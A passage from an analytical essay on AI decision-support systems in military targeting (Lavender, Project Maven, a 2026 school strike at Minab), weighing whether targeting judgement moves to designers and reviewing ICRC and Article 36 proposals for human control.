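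Palantir said that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision, though he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who had no stated part in the inquiry, also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Palantir describes a plausible division of labour, but Central Command's staff seem not to have understood it that way, and errors may well be missed when each side expects the other to catch them.

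All these reports could be right that a human made the last decision, but that person may have had no useful evidence. A reviewer who had the 2019 note or compared the images would probably have rejected the target. People therefore had several chances to correct the error after the database fell out of date. If CNN's sources are right, little chance remained once officials bypassed the warnings, because the staff after them apparently had only the old classification. Cullen suggested in July that the targeting might instead have worked as intended, and that the United States accepted a high risk to civilians to hit an important target. The later reports about the classification make that less likely.

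On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Days earlier, 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request. Central Command declined to comment on the role of AI because of the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that "we're still investigating" and that the United States never targets civilians.

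Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports their point, though mainly because people acted on old intelligence. Speed may have made that worse. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds, although staff could have prepared many of those targets long before.

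Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software now has the job that some staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing. This could work well if the software compares dates and images and the people who receive its warnings have to act on them. If officials can still dismiss alerts to save time, they will presumably be able to dismiss better alerts too.

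The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Investigators began interviewing service members in March, and lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

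### The choices side by side

Except where the table marks something as official, its entries rest on press reports.

| Case | Who chose the sources | Who chose the class | Who set the threshold | Who reviewed | Where the outcome was fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender, Gaza | Israeli intelligence | Army data scientists | Intelligence staff, under pressure for targets | Officers, for about 20 seconds; officially, analysts who examine each target | Class and threshold; the army disputes this |
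| The Gospel, Gaza | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | An analyst (official); time unknown | Unknown |
| Barisha, 2019 | Unknown | Maven's developers ("vehicle") | Unknown | The ground commander; others unknown | The commander's order, after Maven's detection |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Maven's developers, for training; live feeds unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for each strike |
| Minab, 2026 | Staff who kept the main database | Intelligence analysts, years earlier | Unknown, if there was one | Unknown | Probably when officials bypassed the warnings |

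## Does judgement move to the designers? The argument and the replies

By the officers' account, Israeli intelligence staff lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they were short of targets. American intelligence had classified the Minab school as part of a naval base long before two missiles hit it. People apparently approved the strikes in both wars, but it is tempting to say that whoever prepared the information had already made the decision. The relocation argument turns this thought into a general claim about filters:

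1. Choosing a target means picking it from the things one could attack.
2. A filter determines which things the operator can pick from.
3. In practice, operators cannot look beyond the filter's list.
4. So the people who built and configured the filter have largely made the choice.

Not every targeting decision is a choice among alternatives, however. A commander with three missiles and twenty known launchers has to choose among them, and whoever drew up the list has already made part of that choice. But the operator who mistook irrigation pipes for launch rails was trying to decide what one lorry was carrying, and would have faced the same question if it had been the only vehicle in the district. So even if all the premises are true, they show only that designers largely settle which targets come up, not that they settle whether each one is a proper target.

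Whether operators can look beyond the list depends on their working conditions. Officials often answer worries about filters by saying that a reviewer can ignore any recommendation. Klonowska's Lieber Institute post accepts this in principle, but adds that a fast stream of recommendations creates a sense of urgency that makes ignoring one feel risky. A target may move before the reviewer has finished checking, and another recommendation is already on the screen.

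The word "largely" is also hard to define. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the filter removed nearly 99 of every 100 before the operator saw any, so by number of vehicles, the designers did almost all the choosing. But most of the removed vehicles were buses, tractors and family cars that no operator would have attacked. The designers' choices mattered mainly for vehicles that scored close to the threshold.

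### How far the supporters go

Most scholars who worry about filters say that software shapes human judgement or spreads it among more people. They rarely say that all judgement moves to the designers.

Klonowska's argument starts from how international courts judge targeting decisions. They give commanders some discretion and ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision. Lawyers usually think reasonableness depends on the commander's training, experience and values. Klonowska thinks it depends on the whole system, including the sensors, the software, the rules of engagement and the institution's goals. A commander can act in good faith and still rely heavily on how a program sorted the evidence. But Klonowska adds that reasonableness arguably never depended on one person alone, and still counts the commander's judgement as part of it.

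Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this could "constrain or even exclude" meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. One could accept that commanders and operators may lose this involvement and still doubt that designers gain anything.

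In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related complaint that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support software. They blame this on the "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement as long as it shapes the use of force but does not carry it out.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz comes closer to saying that operators no longer decide. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* discusses ATLAS, a US Army programme to put recognition software in ground vehicles so that crews could find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, without classifying them as hostile or not. An army engineer compared it to having an extra soldier in the tank. Schwarz thinks this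 comparison hides the moral difficulty, which lies more in the routine work of selection than in the firing. In Schwarz's view, people who work inside such systems have less and less room to act as moral agents. But Schwarz also doubts that designers fully understand what their systems do, and so does not claim that they have taken over the operator's judgement.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, uses the term "distributed agency" for decisions that arise from people and machines working together. Bode places ways of working on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency, and warns that the human in the loop may be merely ornamental. If an army's practice moves towards the machine end, the designers may have taken over the judgement or nobody may be exercising it, and the spectrum does not distinguish between these cases. Bode points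 out that a machine's design reflects its makers' choices, many of them about values, so its agency is never wholly separate from theirs.

Heller (2023), a lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, makes the boldest version of the claim. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* argues that such weapons do not decide anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. When one kills, "a human has decided to kill", namely whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. That could include a commander who chose the weapon's settings for a mission as well as the engineers.

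Heller's claim is a problem for critics of filters. If choosing the target classes amounts to deciding to kill, then every attack by a fully autonomous weapon also results from a human decision, and the operator seems unnecessary. Critics who want to keep the operator therefore have to show that designers have a large say and also explain why a decision made in advance about a kind of target cannot replace a decision about the target itself.

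### The pilot who never sees the target

Defenders of filters can reply that operators never chose from every possible target. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff at headquarters have already selected, vetted and approved the compound. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon, an aim point and the weather forecast.

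The pilot flies to the area from which the satellite-guided bombs can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. Because of the clouds, the pilot probably never sees the compound or what is around it. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval during the flight. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful. When targets turn up at short notice, pilots may be told so little that they do not know what kind of target they are attacking.

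The pilot looks a lot like the person Article 36 described, who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on. Yet the pilot flies a crewed aircraft, which diplomats tend to treat as the standard case of human control. Ekelhof accepts that one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, and suggests asking instead how the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions.

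The case is a good reply to anyone who thinks the person nearest the weapon must make the judgement. It applies less well to filters. The people who chose the coordinates had studied that particular compound, so the pilot could reasonably trust them. When a filter nominates a lorry, no person has examined that lorry yet, so the operator is doing the headquarters staff's job, not the pilot's. If the operator has 24 seconds and assumes that somebody checked earlier, the lorry may go through the whole process unchecked.

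Human analysts filtered information long before machines did. A commander in 1999 who received a list of twelve bridges from the intelligence staff could not tell which bridges the staff had left out either. Klonowska cites legal scholars who had already shifted attention away from the commander. Asaf Lubin argued that the standard of reasonableness fits intelligence analysts better than commanders, and Shiri Krebs showed that aerial images can strongly affect how commanders perceive a target.

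Machine filters take over some of these analysts' work, but they also do work that nobody was doing. Before Project Maven, nobody watched most of the drone video, so software that scans the unwatched part takes no judgement away from anyone. Where software does replace an analyst, the commander loses someone who could explain why a lorry seemed suspicious and might reconsider on hearing that farmers are laying pipe. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another, while a filter applies the same mistaken assumption wherever the army uses it. But engineers who find that assumption can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of two hundred analysts. Ekelhof expects such technology to increase human control in some settings, by giving people a better picture of the battlefield, and to reduce it in others.

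### What a veto controls

People who think review suffices can accept nearly everything so far, including that designers may have nominated the lorry for bad reasons and that the operator may never learn about the launcher that scored 0.64. But nobody attacks the lorry unless the operator approves it. The veto also lets the operator prevent the error that matters most to the people on the ground. A launcher left off the list may later kill someone, but a farmer wrongly approved as a target is likely to die that day, so the operator's choice matters more to the farmer than any engineer's.

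According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, standing Israeli procedures limit AI to gathering intelligence in the early stages of developing a target. The procedures then require other staff to corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers to check both the facts and whether an attack would be lawful. If people follow these procedures, a filter resembles a police informant, who affects which names the police hear but doesn't control the arrests, because detectives have to build their own case. The 20-second checks that officers described for Lavender's targets are much closer to arresting everyone the informant named.

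Even a working veto gives no control over options that are never presented. In many legislatures, a committee decides which bills reach a vote. The members can defeat any bill the committee sends them, but they cannot pass one that never arrives, so a committee that holds back every tax bill has a great deal of power over taxes. Both the committee and the members have power, and we would learn little about either by adding up their shares.

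An operator is in the same position as the members. With enough time and evidence, the operator can control each attack without controlling which people the campaign as a whole targets. A working veto is enough if the main purpose of human control is to have a person judge every killing beforehand. But if the army's officers are also meant to decide where the violence goes, a veto is not enough, because the filter's settings may have determined much of that without any officer considering it.

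The comparison with a committee has a weakness, though, because committee members read the bills they hold back, while designers don't know that the lorry exists.

### Judging a kind and judging a case

Designers know nothing about a particular attack, so one can argue that they influence it without making a judgement about it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, make a similar point against Heller. They ask whether programming a system in advance, without knowing exactly what it will do, is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment, and whether both involve enough human agency and judgement. Their subject is autonomous weapons, but the doubt also applies to filters. If programming is not deciding, the designers of a filter have not made the operator's decision.

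This is more convincing for some target classes than for others. With Maven's class "vehicle", the commander still had to judge the people at Barisha, whereas a class such as "suspected fighter" already includes a judgement about people. Designers who define that class by phone habits make a general judgement about people they have never met, just as a hospital that refuses transplants to everyone over 75 judges patients it has never seen.

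A doctor who examines a healthy 76-year-old may ask the hospital for an exception. Operators can also ask for one for a person on the list if they have the time and the evidence. If they check only that the target is a man, the general judgement is the only one anybody makes about whether he is a fighter. So more judgement moves to the designers when the class implies that its members may be attacked and the operator's check does not test that implication. The relocation argument might therefore be right about a program that scores people but not about a vehicle detector, even if an army uses both with the same staff and procedures.

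Lavender's designers were reportedly army data scientists and intelligence staff. Any judgement the reviewing officer no longer exercised may therefore have passed to people in another office of the same headquarters, whom a commander could presumably have asked about it.

### Heller and Bo on human failings

Even if judgement does move to the designers, that may not be a loss. In a 2023 article, Heller accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and stays calm. The article reviews decades of psychological research showing that real people suffer from biases, fatigue, stress and anger, especially in combat. Heller predicts that machines will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

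Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, thinks comparing people with machines is the wrong approach, because armies mostly combine the two. It is more useful to ask how a particular combination works. Programmers, data labellers and users all influence the result, and the software influences the users. Their errors are also linked. Bo borrows the idea of a forced error, in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. A reviewer at Minab who had only the outdated classification may have made a forced error.

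Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison properly. Test figures may not hold in battle, and armies publish too little about human errors to provide a benchmark. Recognising an object is also only part of deciding whether the law permits an attack on it. Bo worries about who will take the blame. As automation took over more of the flying in commercial aviation, people still held the pilot responsible, and something similar could happen to the operators of filters.

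Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that most of these objections apply equally to soldiers. Training cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either, or safely expose them to a realistic fear of death. Heller accepts that Lavender and the Gospel give cause for concern. But where Bo quotes a warning that decision-support software can "hamper" its users' autonomy by shaping their choices, Heller argues that "enable" would be the better word if the software helped soldiers identify targets more accurately and so reduced harm to civilians. Heller considers it an open empirical question whether the software will more often hamper or enable its users.

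Software can help a reviewer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that searches news reports, aid workers' documents, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians. Targeting staff seldom have time to read such material. This tool adds to what a reviewer knows about a target, whereas a filter limits which targets the reviewer hears about. An army can buy both in the same package, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the software" helps or hinders reviewers.

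Heller also argues that automation bias does harm only when the machine's advice is wrong. When it is right, the greater danger is undertrust, in which people reject good advice. Heller concludes that people should be in the loop if we cannot trust the machines and out of it if we can. This test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a filter with high overall accuracy can still list mostly civilians. The relevant figure is the share of nominations that are correct at the current threshold and in the current district.

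Bo's point about missing benchmarks is a fair criticism of Heller's optimism, but it also weakens the pessimists' case. Without figures on how often human analysts pick the wrong people, nobody can show that filters do worse. Heller accepts that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that kind of fighting. Armies could apply the same test to a filter by giving analysts old cases with known answers and comparing their results with and without it.

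Such a trial could show whether filters save lives, but not who decides. If the analysts with the filter made fewer mistakes because they followed it closely, judgement would have moved to the designers and civilians would be safer as a result. Heller would welcome that, but Schwarz and Renic would probably still object, because they think it matters that whoever decides to kill can understand what a violent death is.

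### Judgement that nobody exercises

Judgement may neither stay with the operator nor move to the designers, although both sides usually assume that somebody makes it. The operator may have too many nominated targets to judge any of them properly, while the designers do not know what their model has learned.

Schwarz gives reasons to take this seriously. A programmer of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, explained that the team created the data and the training method, but "the moves it then comes up with are out of our hands". In another of Schwarz's examples, researchers trained a network to tell wolves from dogs, but it relied on the snow or grass in the background. Suppose the filter gave the lorry a score of 0.71 because of the farm track, no engineer knows this, and the operator approves the attack after 24 seconds. The army then attacks the lorry although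 nobody had any reason other than the score to think it was a launcher.

Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that moral agency requires enough knowledge to act as a moral agent, a reasonable idea of the likely outcome, freedom from undue pressure, and a way of deciding that is one's own. Schwarz uses these conditions to show how operators fall short. Designers may fall short too. They usually have more time and are under less pressure than an operator, but they cannot foresee the particular attack. If the model learned its criteria from examples, the way of deciding is also hardly their own.

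An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft goes further, concluding that an officer who approves a machine's target is "not verifying anything". It cites a 2023 study in which developers with full access to a model could not reliably reconstruct why it classified something as it did. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* is more cautious, warning that operators may increasingly confirm a model's logic when they should challenge it.

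The conclusion in Responsible Statecraft is too strong. An officer can see that a lorry is carrying pipe without knowing why the filter picked it, and a patrol's report is just as useful whether the filter was responding to the pipes or to the track. Operators can't check the machine's reasoning when its criteria are opaque, but they can still check its answer if they have separate evidence. This check is much harder with people scored on their phone records.

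Designers can sometimes find out what a model has learned. The wolf example comes from research on explaining what classifiers respond to. Even when engineers cannot explain why a model flags farm lorries, they can test it and count how many it flags.

A test like that preserves human judgement about how many mistakes to accept. If the officers' account is right, whoever approved the use of Lavender's lists after the sample check could expect about one person in ten on them to have no link to Hamas, and decided to go ahead. That was a human judgement about thousands of people at once. If nobody then examined the individual names, judgement about each person was lost, while judgement about the acceptable number of mistakes moved to whoever approved the lists. The claims that judgement moves and that it disappears can therefore both be true of the same filter, because they concern different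 judgements.

Heller judges a weapon by its results, and on that view a decision about error rates may be enough, provided the rate is lower than soldiers would achieve. But it cannot be enough, however low the error rate, for someone who thinks each person is owed an individual decision.

### Telling the outcomes apart

An army could find out which of these is happening in its own targeting cells. The table lists the expected results in the clearest cases.

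| Test | Operators still judge | Designers have judged | Nobody has judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put known false alarms on the list | Operators reject most of them | Operators approve most of them | Operators approve most of them |
| Ask designers to predict the scores of new and altered pictures | Either result is possible | Most predictions are right | Most predictions are wrong |
| Ask why a target was approved | Operators cite evidence about that target | Designers can defend the criteria that put it on the list | People can cite only the score |

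The false alarms show whether operators are judging the nominations. Twenty of them, scattered through several days of work, would give a rough answer. An operator who catches only half of all false alarms would catch 18 or more out of 20 in about one test in 5,000. The inspectors must include some that are hard to spot, because if all twenty are obvious mistakes, such as buses, the operators may pass easily and still approve every lorry carrying pipe. The operators also must not know when a test is under way, since anyone would look more carefully then.

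Inspectors could test whether judgement has moved to the designers or been lost by asking them to predict the filter's output. They could take a picture of a launcher on sand, change the sand to tarmac, and ask the designers what score the edited picture will get. If the designers expect no change and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.40, they learn that the filter was using a criterion they did not choose. For a "suspected fighter" class, the inspectors could invent the phone records of a migrant worker who changes prepaid cards every month. If the designers correctly predict that the filter will flag this person, they know what they have built and ought to be able to defend it.

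None of this would reveal what the list leaves out. The results would probably also vary within a single army. The same operators might reliably recognise farm machinery in clear video but approve nearly everyone whom another program had scored on phone records. An operator who rejects 18 of 20 false alarms in the first hour of a shift may reject far fewer in the eighth, even though the filter's settings and the written procedure are the same.

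## What the ICRC and Article 36 ask for

If an army secretly added false alarms to its target lists and operators approved most of them, it could keep the filter, slow the work down, retrain the operators and test the model again, which is roughly what the ICRC recommends. Article 36, the British campaign group, wants states to switch such systems off now, without waiting for test results, and leave them off until international rules exist.

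Both organisations worked on autonomous weapons before turning to decision support. Only some of their ideas about weapons apply to filters.

### The ICRC's position on decision support

The ICRC, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by war, gives its fullest account of decision support in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It says that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. Software can do technical work, and its output may inform people's legal judgement but must not replace it, because the law binds people.

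The ICRC doubts that this will happen by itself. It warns that someone may launch an attack solely because a system recommended it, "effectively serving as a human rubber stamp". One cause is automation bias, and another is that users often cannot tell how a machine-learning model reached its output. Errors can also build up when one program feeds another. Suppose one program matches phones to their owners, a second scores the owners as suspected fighters, a third predicts when each of them will be at home, and the reviewer sees only the finished file. If each program is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, about 14 of every 100 results contain at least one error (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

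Training data also go out of date once the fighting starts, because the enemy adapts. A launcher crew that learns which features the filter detects may start parking in barns.

The ICRC nevertheless accepts decision support in principle. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, and the ICRC thinks careful use of AI could help them collect public information about where civilians are, or choose a weapon that does less damage around the target. It warns on an FAQ page that software cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and will only carry it out faster and on a larger scale. If an army accepts 15 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, as officers said Israel's did, a more accurate filter does not change that number.

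The ICRC has treated decision support as less urgent than autonomous weapons. Its 2019 position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, updated in 2021, observed that the same type of software could control a weapon or only advise on targets, but gave weapons priority. The ICRC published *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025 and reissued it with a summary in March 2026. The summary lists the use of AI in targeting among the trends that threaten existing legal limits, but the paper does not cover decision-support systems.

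The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* asks governments for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and for "structured discussions" on military AI more generally. The ICRC (2026) repeated its call for a treaty on 20 November, when the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Four days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council more broadly that human control must limit every weapon, technology and method of war.

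### What the recommendations say about sources, classes and thresholds

The annex to the 2025 submission consists of sixteen preliminary recommendations on decision support. The ICRC addresses them to "users", who include commanders, and to "developers", meaning everyone involved in designing, developing or programming a system.

Its most specific advice is that developers and users should make sure a system's data are reliable and represent the place where the army will use it, including where civilians are, how they move and how they behave. A design team building a launcher detector naturally collects pictures of launchers and treats everything else as background. The team would also need to find out what farmers in the district carry on their lorries, and at what time of year.

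The ICRC also wants the screen to show users how much weight each dataset has and how current it is. This might not have helped at Minab, where senior officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence. Another recommendation would have been more relevant there: users should check an output against all other reasonably available information and never rely on it alone.

The annex is vaguer on target classes. No recommendation covers who may define a "suspected fighter" or what evidence the definition may rest on. The ICRC asks developers to reduce bias and to involve advisers from different disciplines and backgrounds. An adviser who knew the local migrant workers might well have objected to treating prepaid phones as a sign of enemy status. The ICRC also asks armies to consider whether to use such a system at all, and to restrict it to tasks that have clearly defined goals and for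 which they have tested it. Finding a "missile launcher" meets those conditions much more easily than finding a "suspected fighter".

Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl are blunter in the 2024 post that opened an ICRC blog series on military decision-making. They write that nobody can convert the assessments that the law of war requires into formulas or numerical values. They urge particular caution with software that predicts the risk posed by individuals or groups, and think that using such predictions in decisions about force may be unlawful, depending on the training data. This comes close to objecting to scoring people at all, which the annex does not do.

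The annex rules out one use of software against people, which is letting a decision-support system feed target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. The ICRC therefore wants to ban a program from sending names straight to an armed drone that attacks without further human intervention, but if an officer looks at each name for 20 seconds first, the rest of the recommendations apply instead.

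None of the sixteen mentions thresholds. Under the closest one, developers should re-test a system whenever its intended use changes or a modification alters its function or effects. Under another, states should update their legal reviews in the same circumstances. Lowering a threshold surely alters a filter's effects, as it did in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles.

The ICRC assigns the duty to re-test only to developers. It is unclear whether the Israeli intelligence staff who reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold were developers, in the ICRC's sense, or users who had changed a setting. Staff who wanted to avoid re-testing would presumably say they were users.

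### Use, after-action reviews and accountability

The remaining recommendations are mostly about the people who use the software. Armed forces should train users to understand the software's weaknesses and their own automation bias. They should also consider how to keep up "tactical patience", the long-standing practice of waiting before acting, which may mean deliberately slowing some steps down. After using a system, they should review how reliable it was, how people responded to it and what happened to civilians. If the review finds a problem, they should have a process for suspending the system until they have modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it.

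An honest review of this kind would probably have caught the irrigation pipes. Investigators who review past attacks are less likely to learn about the launcher that scored 0.64, because it was not attacked. The ICRC does mention that other sources may show a system's outputs to be "incomplete", but an army would have to search the raw data for missed targets to find out whether its system had left any out.

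The annex lists accountability as one of its eight main concerns, but none of the recommendations deals with it separately. Commanders and combatants remain accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful. The ICRC tells developers what they should do but doesn't say who would hold them to it.

There is also a limit to what developers can do. Bruun and Goussac write that efforts to make military AI "lawful by design" need a clear understanding of what we cannot, and should not, expect of industry. A company can test a filter on farm lorries, but it does not know which district the army will choose or how many seconds the commander will allow for each target nomination. Testing practices are also unsettled, and in June 2026 Human Rights Watch was still asking states to set up a process for developing common good practices on testing and validation.

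### Where this leaves the relocation argument

The ICRC does not discuss the relocation argument by name, but contributors to its blog accept much of what the argument's supporters say. Zhou and Greipl note that decision support systems can highlight some data points and select features without human intervention, and so are likely to significantly affect decisions to use force. Geairon (2026) goes further, arguing that decision support is "quietly but substantively" reshaping matters by structuring what decision-makers can foresee, compare and justify.

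The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must make the legal judgements about an attack and answer for the result, whatever the software does. The relocation argument is about who makes those judgements in practice, so the two could both be right about the same attack. A commander may be fully accountable for killing a man whom data scientists classified as a fighter, even if nobody reviewed that classification. The ICRC therefore rejects the relocation argument as a matter of law but largely avoids the question of who judges in practice. The word "plan" complicates even the legal position, because intelligence staff who lower a threshold to fill a target list might count as planning attacks.

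The ICRC's position is most open to criticism where it treats the same model differently in a weapon and in a filter. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose actions users cannot understand, predict and explain. It argues that users lack control over the effects of such weapons, which potentially makes the weapons indiscriminate by nature. But when the same opaque model is used in a filter, the ICRC asks for a better interface, more tests and a well-trained operator.

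This is defensible because an operator can check an opaque filter's output without understanding how the filter produced it. But checking takes time and separate evidence, and the ICRC itself warns that operators may approve outputs without checking them.

The annex also does not specify how much time is enough. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on how long they operate, over what area and on what scale. It proposes no similar cap on how many nominations one person may review in a day, though such a cap would be possible. The duty to check other sources covers only what is "reasonably available", so an army that allows 24 seconds for each vehicle could claim that no other source was available in that time. The ICRC would surely reject that reading, and its advice on tactical patience weighs against it. But the advice is only to "consider" patience, so a commander short of targets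 could follow it with little delay.

### Article 36, from single attacks to target profiles

Article 36 began in 2013 by demanding meaningful human control "over individual attacks". It has since examined more closely what happens before an attack.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) explains why the group talks about control as well as judgement. The group sees control as the way a person's judgement affects how a machine works, so control includes how people develop and later manage a technology. The group therefore proposed that officials who review new weapons for a state ask how the machine categorises targets, which military objects match the categories, which other objects or people also match them, and what might make the matching less reliable in a different place.

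Article 36 wanted new reviews after software changes and whenever an army connected existing parts in a new way. If an armed drone that had worked under direct human control began to take its targets from a separate computer, reviewers would have to examine the two together. Article 36 also asked for accountability "beyond command responsibility" for how well the system and its components perform technically. That goes further than the ICRC's annex because it would make somebody answer for the model. The group did not think national reviews would be enough without a new international duty to ensure human control.

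In August 2019, Richard Moyes developed the idea of the target profile in a paper for Article 36. Landmines are the simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off when something presses on it with a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Its makers intend it for enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a child or a goat also matches the profile. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms, but researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down harder than that.

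Moyes concludes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent". It leaves out some things that people want to attack and includes some that they don't. A very narrow profile misses targets, while a crude one catches more bystanders. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a filter's threshold. The 2019 paper covers weapons that apply force without anyone evaluating the sensor data, so it doesn't cover filters. But a filter's class and threshold do the same sorting as a mine's pressure plate, except that an operator comes between the match and the attack.

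### What a commander inherits from the designers

If Moyes is right about profiles, designers make real decisions about what kinds of things will be targeted, long before an attack. Whoever chose the 10-kilogram threshold decided what would set off every mine of that model. The Article 36 paper does not conclude that this relieves commanders of responsibility. It asks them to understand the profile the designers chose, including everything that will match it by mistake.

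Commanders can do this only if the testers tell them what else the weapon detects. In one of Moyes's examples, a weapon looks for the heat of vehicle engines. Testers could try it on armoured vehicles alone and then tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. The test results would be true, but the commander would not know that buses match too. Saying that a filter "finds 80 percent of launchers" has the same fault, because the commander also needs to know that it flags things such as lorries with long pipes and cranes on their way to building sites.

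A profile's results also depend on where people use it. Moyes points out that a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. With setting A from the earlier example, 40 of about 140 nominations were military, or 29 percent. A commander can raise that share, without any change by the designer, by using the same filter at the same threshold in a district with 50 military vehicles and only 1,950 civilian ones. The filter still flags 40 military vehicles there but only about 20 civilian ones, so 67 percent of its nominations are military.

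This is a problem for the simplest version of the relocation argument, because designers determine only part of the outcome, even with a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 wants commanders to keep control of the rest by limiting where, for how long and how many times a weapon can apply force.

This arrangement is harder to maintain when the criteria are learned. If a model learned to identify launchers from examples, its false alarms may have nothing in common that a person would notice, and a commander cannot plan around them. In November 2019, a policy note from Article 36 proposed prohibiting weapons with learned profiles when commanders do not know the actual conditions under which the weapons will apply force. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) is slightly less restrictive. It proposes that states agree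 on a general duty to understand the system, then examine whether a particular learned profile, such as one of an enemy tank, is compatible with that duty.

The group has made no such allowance for weapons that target people. Moyes objects to reducing people to data points in order to kill them, and doubts that any marker could reliably separate fighters from civilians. Officials may still accept a poor marker. The Article 36 paper cites a 2012 New York Times report that the American government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. A presidential aide called this a "wild oversimplification". Moyes asks why people who accept such a marker for counting the dead would not accept it for choosing targets. The reported check on Lavender's nominations was mainly that the target was a man, which added little beyond this marker.

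### The 2026 call for a halt

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) extend the group's demands from weapons to systems that filter targets. In their statement, dated 27 March, they ask states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules and safeguards are in place. They want the rules to prevent such systems from being "the primary basis for life and death decisions". They also want states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results, and they want people to be able to trace how a system was involved.

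The statement also proposes a right to keep one's personal data out of these systems. This right would affect the earliest design choice, which is what data sources to use. A company that holds phone records could respect it by refusing to hand them over. An intelligence service that intercepts an enemy population's calls is unlikely to ask for consent, and fighters would want to join any opt-out list. So the proposal would probably restrain companies more than armies.

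Article 36 calls for a halt mainly because it has so far seen more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and it argues that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh actual harm. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* describes a joint statement that also calls for a halt. Its signatories argue that having a human in the loop may become a formality when a system generates targets too fast for anyone to review properly. They also want technology companies to stop selling or servicing decision-support software for targeting people.

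Article 36 supports about half of the relocation argument. It agrees that final human approval may mean very little, and it wrote in 2024 that a machine that separated combatants from civilians would take over determinations that belong to a human commander. But the group doesn't say that this judgement passes to designers. Moyes's 2019 paper ends with the worry that technology and bureaucracy will gradually absorb human legal authority, which sounds closer to the view that nobody judges.

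The demand for a halt fits poorly with the group's treatment of weapons, which separates systems that target people from systems that target objects. It wants to ban the first and mostly regulate the second. Article 36 accepts anti-missile systems because their users know what will trigger them and can control where and for how long they operate. The halt makes no such distinction and covers both a program that scores people on their phone records and one that spots warships on an empty sea. If the halt were applied literally, a navy could keep a gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself but would have to switch off the software that shows an officer a picture of the ship that launched them.

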